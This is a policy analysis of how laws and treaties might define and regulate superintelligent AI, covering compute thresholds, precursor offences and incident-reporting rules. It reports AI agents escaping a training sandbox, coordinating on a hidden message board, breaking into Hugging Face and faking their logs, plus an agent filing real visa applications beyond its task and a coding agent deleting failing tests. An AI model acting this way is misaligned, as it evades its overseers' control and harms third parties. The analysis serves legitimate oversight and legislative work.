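On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The report describes autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that is "capable of" finding and attacking a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called this description "workable and principled" when it appeared in the draft, and urged governments not to weaken it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

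The legal scholar Aurel Sari is less satisfied in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He points out that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helped a weapon, such as a weather station sending data to a missile battery that could fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. He adds that "capable" widens the description further, perhaps to any component that might contribute to an attack.

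The word "system" would cause the same trouble in a definition of ASI. If each agent in the July escape were tested against the definition separately, the law might not prohibit any of them, but if they were tested together, someone would have to decide which agents, tools and computers count as part of the system.

The Review Conference, where member states assess the convention about every five years, then met in Geneva for five days. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the call for a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Because of the consensus rule, their opposition was enough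 to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Early on Saturday 21 November, after talks through the night, the member states agreed that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". Governments will decide whether to make it binding only after the group has finished. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down, and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that it fell well short of the binding ban that many states had sought.

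The definition wasn't the main obstacle. All the members had accepted a fairly broad one eleven weeks earlier, probably in part because it committed them to nothing. The December draft even left room to modify the description later and exclude certain types of weapon. The members stopped agreeing when they had to choose whether to be bound. Governments may likewise agree on a description of ASI for a study or a declaration, then renegotiate all of it once a prohibition depends on it.

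### Off switches for AI

The weapons talks suggest that a government under pressure to ban ASI but unwilling to stop building advanced AI will offer to ban AI that no human can switch off. It could sign such a treaty without giving up much and say that humans can switch off all of its own systems.

But a ban of this kind would have more effect on AI than on weapons. An army that doesn't want an unstoppable drone can fit an off switch and be fairly sure it will work, because the drone won't resist being turned off. An AI developer can't be as sure, and a company in a hurry might mistakenly build a system that resists shutdown, even if nobody there wants one. Kania's objection is therefore much weaker if the law also punishes recklessness, as the British bill would.

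Legislators could also copy the duties. A statute might require a developer to know where every copy of a model is running, to be able to stop them all within an hour, and to demonstrate this to an inspector. A prosecutor could then rely on OpenAI's delay in noticing the July escape without having to consider whether the agents could have defeated the British state. For the models companies run today, these duties are a better use of the idea of control than any of the definitions of ASI.

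For ASI, the duty has the same weakness as a test. A system that could defeat its off switch might obey during an inspection and resist later. A developer who discovered this would be in breach of the duty, but nobody could make the developer comply any more. Legislators would still need an upper tier that prohibits systems too capable for the duty to be reliable, and they would have to say how to recognise such systems. The Sanders–Casar bill already has roughly this structure, with charters for large systems and a ban on ASI, and its difficulties are all in the definition of the upper tier.

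The weapons rules also tolerate mistakes that an ASI ban could not. A drone runs out of fuel, and an army can limit where it operates, whereas an escaped AI system can copy itself. The December draft lets governments keep a few unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Supporters of an ASI ban could not accept a similar exemption, because they fear that a single system would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

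## Replacing the control test with thresholds, precursors and presumptions

ControlAI's bill and the treaty by Scher and colleagues both define ASI in terms that are very hard to apply, but they also contain simpler rules that would decide most cases. Under the bill, a court could convict a developer of facilitating ASI without asking whether any system could defeat the police. Under the treaty, an inspector could establish a breach by adding up arithmetic operations.

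### Improving a skill

The British bill regulates three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must list | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Resource (clause 4) | Compute | Large suppliers record who gets it, how much and for what purpose |
| Skill (clause 5) | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Work designed to improve a skill counts as facilitating ASI |
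| Accelerant (clause 6) | Automated AI research | Intentional work on it is an offence in itself |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but the bill sets no limit on how much a developer may use. Suppliers only have to keep records and report any customer they suspect of committing an offence. The criminal law applies to skills and accelerants.

A system would need roughly these four skills to escape and then threaten a government. It would have to get into other computers, pay for more of them, persuade people to help and perhaps obtain weapons. Evaluators already test models for some of these skills.

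Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose model repairs software, tests the model on practice break-ins, and it succeeds 20 per cent of the time in January and 60 per cent in June. If Larkfield set out to achieve this, clause 7(2)(a) treats its work as designed to facilitate ASI, because the work aimed at a "material improvement" in a listed skill. If the improvement was accidental, clause 8(2) presumes there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating ASI. For the recklessness offence, the prosecution would then have to prove only that a reasonable developer would have considered the risk properly or stopped. In neither case would the prosecution have to compare the model with the police or the army.

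The bill doesn't specify how good at hacking a model has to be. Under clause 13(2), an improvement is material if an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" in that skill. The comparison is with the system's earlier ability, so a student who raised a small model's success rate from 2 to 10 per cent might meet the test even if commercial models succeeded 90 per cent of the time. It is also unclear what to compare a newly trained model with, since it has no earlier version.

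Clause 13(2) defines "material" only "for the purposes of this section", which deals with precautions. Clauses 7 and 8, which can lead to a life sentence, use the same word without defining it. A court would probably apply the clause 13(2) definition to them too.

Strict enforcement would stop much ordinary AI development. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at attacking it too, and clause 13(4)(c) reflects this overlap by requiring developers to manage abilities that are likely to carry over into a listed skill. ControlAI may want the ban to be that broad, but someone reading clause 3, which refers to neutralising the armed forces, would be unlikely to expect it.

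### Can a developer rebut the presumption?

Clause 8(3) lets a court infer recklessness from a breach of the prescribed precautions "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Clause 8(2) doesn't include those words, and a prosecutor could argue that the drafters left them out on purpose, so that a developer can't dispute the risk once a skill has improved.

A British court would probably resist that reading. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain cannabis, and French law presumed him responsible for what he was carrying. The European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction but held that countries must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits and take account of what is at stake. With a life sentence at stake, Larkfield should at least be able to call experts to testify that its model was nowhere near ASI. Those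 experts would still have to apply clause 3. The presumption would help the prosecution if Larkfield had no such evidence.

The offence of working on an accelerant avoids this difficulty because prosecutors don't have to prove that the work created any risk of ASI. It covers work on enabling AI to do AI research "with material autonomy", meaning that the AI influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore stay within the law by having a researcher approve every stage.

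An inspector could check this control element by reading the approval records and questioning the researcher. But a tired researcher might approve everything. For skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count under clause 5(4), but clause 6 has no matching rule for research.

### Lists that break the circle

The bill defines precursors by their connection to ASI, so on their own those definitions are no clearer than clause 3. The Home Secretary's lists solve most of this problem. A court doesn't have to decide how close an AI that is good at hacking is to ASI, because the bill requires the Home Secretary to list hacking. The problem returns if ministers add skills that the bill doesn't name, since an added skill must still indicate closeness to ASI. A defendant could argue that the skill doesn't, and that the regulation is therefore invalid. In *Boddington v. British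 Transport Police* (1998), the House of Lords accepted that a man prosecuted for smoking on a train could defend himself by challenging the legality of the ban, although his challenge failed. Judges would probably defer to the Home Secretary, but they would need some idea of what ASI is to review the decision.

The bill could also take effect before the lists exist. It would come into force three months after becoming law. It gives ministers six months to prepare emergency plans but sets no deadline for the lists, so a government that had opposed the bill might delay making them. Until the Home Secretary acted, no skill would legally count as a precursor, and prosecutors could rely only on clause 3.

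### Assuming what a developer is trying to do

The treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on a deeming clause, a provision that treats one fact as if it were another. If AI development breaks the limits on training and the treaty's technical body has not explicitly authorised it, everyone "shall" assume that its aim is to create ASI. The accused government has no chance to prove otherwise.

Suppose a meteorological office trains a weather model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without asking permission. Even if nobody believes the office wanted to build ASI, the treaty treats it as if it did. This is harsh on the office, but it prevents a government from hiding a dangerous project behind an innocent explanation. The office could have applied for an exemption, because the technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

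The limits work as follows:

- **Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP**, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP**, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse.
- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP**, training is illegal without an exemption.
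- **For further training of models that predate the treaty**, the limit is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments can't recall the ones that developers have published, but they can try to prevent major upgrades.

In the range that needs approval, Scher and colleagues would let developers use only techniques on an approved list. The list would cover model design, training algorithms, data preparation and anything else that shapes the model's parameters. A developer who used an unlisted method would be in breach even if the resulting model was harmless. They would also treat a new method as evidence that someone had carried out forbidden research.

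### A week on 16 chips

The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say that 16 of them would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. They put the speed of one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 can perform

16 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1.584 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

Dividing 10<sup>22</sup> by that speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

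The claim is right if the chips run at their full theoretical speed, which they don't in practice. At half that speed, the run would take a little over two weeks. But an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full. A developer using 8-bit numbers at half the theoretical speed would need about a week.

The same 16 chips would need two years at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The chip limit therefore supports the training limit, because anyone trying to break the higher limit quickly would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to look for.

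### Higher and hidden thresholds

S. 2938, the testing bill in the U.S. Congress, applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the treaty's main limit. The threshold is higher partly because the bill requires testing and bans only deployment by developers who don't take part. But it seems too high even for testing. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as near the state of the art in August 2025. Senators introduced the bill a month later, and it would not require testing for a model trained with that much compute, which is about 33 times below the threshold.

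Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets no numerical threshold. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to "covered frontier models" without defining them. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to be covered. Developers may ask whether their models are covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners.

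The order has a capability element but no control element. An agency can raise or lower its benchmark as models improve, so this approach is more adaptable than a number in a statute, but outsiders can't tell where the threshold is. The administration settled the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it had not published them. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions outsiders couldn't answer.

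Secrecy would matter less if the scheme were voluntary, as the order says, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it isn't. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export law. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The argument has merit, because a company that has seen a rival lose its products will be more wary of refusing a government request.

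A secret threshold could not support a criminal offence, because nobody could know how to comply with it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure that tells developers whether to expect a review. Export officials have long done this for encryption, publishing the relevant key lengths but keeping their assessment methods secret.

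### How the chemical weapons treaty uses two layers

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a good model for combining a broad ban with measurable rules. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

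A separate annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful uses, and no country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year.

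The broad definition still matters because the schedules are incomplete. Chlorine isn't on any of them because water companies and factories use it widely. Yet international investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped it on towns, and doing so was plainly a breach. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 wasn't listed either, but it was already a chemical weapon under the purpose test. Member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year.

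The ASI drafts also support a broad ban with lists and limits, but their broad definitions are much harder to apply to something the lists miss. Investigators can identify chlorine in a sample, and a bomb casing is good evidence of what someone meant to do with the chlorine. But if a developer built a dangerous system with an unlisted technique and little compute, investigators would have to show that it could destroy humanity or defeat the British authorities.

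Purpose is also a poor guide to the danger, since a developer with good intentions might lose control of a system. A test based on purpose would help only against developers who were openly trying to build superintelligence.

### How a fixed limit loses force

Scher and colleagues compare their limits with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The comparison is fair as far as measurement goes, but a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy now as in 1974, whereas developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

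Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Progress may now be faster. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that AI might soon double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and at least one analyst thought it already had. Progress in capabilities includes more than efficiency gains, but if those gains also came twice as fast, the compute needed would fall to a ninth each year.

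If nobody changed the treaty's limits for two years, the results would be:

| After two years | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises ninefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's compute that a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Limit needed to keep abilities at today's level | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Number of unmonitored H100s needed to match that limit | 1.8 | 0.2 |

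After about 15 months at the slower rate, a developer could lawfully match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. At the faster rate, the limit on training would have to fall almost to the level at which the treaty now requires no approval at all. Progress may also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

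The limits also leave out the compute used for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a thousand copies each produced ten million tokens, they would use about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. That is a fifth of the treaty's lowest threshold, but none of it would count, because running a model doesn't change its parameters. More than a thousand agents took part in the July escape, and a limit on training doesn't cover how many copies are running.

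De Mooy adds that developers can change a model's capabilities through further training that uses relatively little compute. The treaty's separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for older models addresses this, at least for large upgrades. S. 2938 has no separate limit and doesn't specify whether later training counts towards its total.

### What defenders of compute limits can answer

The best reply is that compute is the only measure available before training. Any developer can calculate it then, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities. De Mooy accepts this advantage and objects mainly to treating compute as a definition of risk. She would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and combine it with tests of dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training.

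Scher and colleagues can't fully accept that compromise, because they want to prevent dangerous models from existing. They would ban research that makes AI training more efficient, and the list of approved techniques would keep new methods out of any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If this worked, the figures in the table would be far too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But an idea for a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre, and smaller runs would remain exempt from the list.

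Their answer to inference is to set the training limit low enough that no model could cause a catastrophe merely by running.

Regulators can also change a limit if the law lets them act quickly. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. Either country would have a strong reason to do so if it had a promising project just below the old limit.

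S. 2938 would be much slower to update, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before a new definition took effect. Its sponsors evidently saw the problem, since the bill asks officials to recommend ways to keep up with gains in efficiency. The British bill is better in this respect because it has no compute limit to go out of date and requires the Home Secretary to review the reasoning behind the prescribed precautions at least every six months.

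A drafter could reverse the default by dividing the limit by three each year unless regulators voted to keep it. Developers would know future limits in advance, and a country that wanted a looser rule would have to win support for it. But the limit can't keep falling forever. As the table shows, the matching limit on chips could fall below a single H100 within two years, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers. Their case for controlling research follows from these constraints, but many people who would accept a limit on data centres would object strongly to a ban on publishing algorithms.

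### What is left for the headline definition

The definition of ASI does not affect who must submit to testing under S. 2938. In the treaty, it matters mainly for systems that stay within every limit. Article I forbids governments to develop ASI "by any means", so a government that built it with very little compute would still be in breach, though proving this would require showing that the system was ASI. The definition also explains why the limits exist, which would help the technical body decide when to tighten them and which exemptions to grant.

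Clause 3 of the British bill still limits which precursors ministers can add, and it covers a developer who reaches ASI by a route that nobody listed. It is also essential to clause 9, on deploying or operating an ASI system, because the rules about precursor skills apply only to development. If Larkfield improved its model's hacking skills and a bank then ran the model, prosecutors could use the presumption against Larkfield but would have to prove against the bank that the model was ASI.

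The bill by Sanders and Casar also has two layers. It bans ASI, and it pauses advanced AI development until a new agency has written its rules. The pause is easier to enforce than the ban, but it is temporary. Once it ended, companies could apply to build large systems again, and the law would depend much more on its definition of ASI.

The British bill has the opposite problem. Its rules on skills would let prosecutors convict people of an ASI offence for making a modest system better at hacking, with the same maximum sentence as for building a system that could overpower the state. A judge could take the difference into account when sentencing. But if Parliament wants to prohibit work on those skills, it could create a separate offence with its own penalty, without treating every such developer as if they were helping to build a superintelligence.

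## Using loss of control as an incident that triggers duties

Legislators can regulate developers above a certain size and treat loss of control as an incident that triggers duties, much as environmental law treats an oil spill. When it happens, the developer has to report it, shut the system down or let investigators in. Because these duties depend on what a model has already done, nobody has to predict which systems could escape control.

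California and the European Union have laws in force under which a loss of control triggers legal duties, and a bill in Congress would add a power to order shutdowns. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test case for both the existing laws and the bill.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July. Most of the detail is in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August.

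In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. For much of this training, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in shared internal software, which the agents gradually turned into a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't know about the message board. They fixed the faults they found, and OpenAI resumed testing its models' hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

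Agents that were stuck on the test problems looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. They took a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and, on 19 July, gained full control of a research cluster. Most of them already had the correct answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

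An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. On 20 July the company connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July, and it told the public on 21 July. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports no effect on its customers' data. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

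### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the definition, which has four parts:

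1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
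3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". This matters less than it would in a ban, because an official investigating an incident starts with a visible injury and then asks how it happened. But requiring an injury also excludes nearly all the earlier events that a government would want to know about so it could prevent one.

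Nobody was hurt in July, so only the fourth part could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each of its conditions shortly after the hack. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought the exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to attack a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since the hack did little financial damage.

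KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exception, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI was testing something else.

On 10 August a state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own investigation. Mission Local reported that the investigation found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to prove. California could still reasonably conclude that the last condition wasn't met, but Snow gave his answer before that evidence was public.

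Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether an incident reveals deception or greater risk, although the report is meant to start that investigation. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient grounds for a report but add others, such as an unexpected result that reveals advanced hacking ability or a security failure.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes an earlier, broader version of New York's bill. It covered the escape of a model, or loss of control over one, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm. New York and Illinois now use the same definition as California.

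On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directs officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for wider reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would become law only if the legislature passed them.

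### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

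This definition does not require a loss of control. A model under its operator's control could cause a serious incident by giving a patient lethal advice, but a model's escape would not count if it did no damage. The international convention on civil aviation, by contrast, defines a "serious incident" as an event with a high probability of an accident, so a near miss between two airliners qualifies even though nobody is hurt.

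The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is closer to the aviation rule. It sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that a model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July.

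OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the Act may not have required it to. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and a model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the hacking. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. Any legal duty to report may therefore have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did less of the damage. GovAI also points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation after a report.

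### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and then annually.

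When computing power is measured in dollars, a model can fall below the threshold just because chips become cheaper to rent. If an H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million. At $1 an hour, the same training costs $70 million and falls below the threshold, although the resulting model is just as capable. The revenue condition leaves a bigger gap, because it would exempt a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing, even if it had the most dangerous model in the world. SB 53's reporting duty has no revenue condition, but its penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm O'Melveny puts those penalties at up to $1 million per violation.

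A covered incident under the federal bill is any of these:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

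Only the second requires harm, so the bill is much broader than SB 53. The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

A covered company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and would have to be able to shut its systems down at all times. Once the Homeland Security Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The penalty would be up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

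Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as an incident under the bill. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, has to take place in a controlled environment under the bill's definition, but the bill doesn't define other structured testing. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout July. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The government's reading is more sensible, but a company facing daily fines would contest it.

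The agents' conduct in May is easier to classify because they were in training, not testing, when they began using the message board and got onto the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. The bill might therefore have required a report about that conduct but not about the attack on another company.

The exclusion may be an accident of timing, since the bill's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. But *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the break-in and the government's use of export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. A user who gets round a model's safeguards hasn't caused a covered incident, because the model needn't have concealed anything or pursued a goal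 of its own, so on that evidence alone the Secretary couldn't have ordered Anthropic to do anything.

### Seven ways to lose control

S. 2938, the testing bill in the U.S. Congress, also uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", separately from its definition of ASI. Here it means that an AI system does any of the following:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
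3. changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
4. operates beyond its intended scope;
5. pursues goals other than the intended ones;
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

The first item covers a chatbot that writes 130 words after a user asks for 100. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day and disobeys an instruction once in every 10,000 requests would produce 10,000 loss-of-control scenarios a day. A court might use the last item's reference to harm to humanity to narrow the other six, but the grammar doesn't support that.

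S. 2938 doesn't require anyone to report loss-of-control scenarios. It treats them as one kind of "adverse AI incident", and the Department of Energy would test systems to estimate how likely such incidents are. For any widely used chatbot, the estimate would be close to 100 per cent, which would give Congress no useful information. If a later reporting law used the same wording, the agency would receive more reports than it could handle.

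The same problem affects the AI Kill Switch Act, though less severely. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Drafters could require that the system also crossed a security boundary, gained unauthorized access, or resisted correction. Engineers can usually check for these in a log, and the added requirement would cover the July incident but not the long-winded chatbot.

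| Text | Does the July incident count? | Main reason | What follows if an incident counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | No, according to a state official | No injuries, and a demanding test for deception | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Probably, at least for the released model | The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Report to the AI Office, within five days for a breach of this kind |
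| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The conduct in training, probably; the hack, disputed | Exclusion for structured testing | Report within 15 days and a possible shutdown order |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Yes | The agents broke rules, exceeded their scope and pursued unintended goals | No duty; the category only guides official testing |

### Dates, logs and the developer's own eyes

An incident rule is far easier to enforce than a ban on systems that could defeat the state, because experts don't have to agree about what a model might do against an army. Investigators can read server logs, interview the victim and establish when an agent entered a network. To prove late reporting, a regulator needs to show when the company found out about the incident and when it reported it.

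The date of discovery can be hard to establish. If OpenAI discovered the problem when one of its teams saw agents on the internet in late May, a 15-day deadline would have expired around 10 June, but it would have expired on 4 August if discovery means the day the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies whose knowledge counts. Courts often have to decide what a company knew, though, and a drafter could settle the point in one sentence.

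A more serious weakness is that the developer usually has to notice the incident first. Newsom's order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies "in some instances undetected for months". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October.

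A developer that monitors its agents closely will have more incidents to report than one that never reads its logs, which can truthfully report nothing. A statute could correct this by requiring companies to monitor their agents, and by starting the reporting deadline when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. Victims can also detect and report incidents. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and SB 53 lets members of the public file reports, although a victim may not know whose model attacked it.

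A report may also contain very little. According to Counsel Stack, California's form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state can't release the report under its public records law. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but according to Mission Local they covered only 18 days and agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. A regulator with legal power to investigate wouldn't have to accept such terms.

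### Failures that people can recover from

The case for relying on incidents is strongest when people can repair the damage and learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Incident reports give governments evidence without requiring them to prohibit models that may be harmless. After the July hack, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, delayed some training and tightened its security, and Hugging Face repaired its systems.

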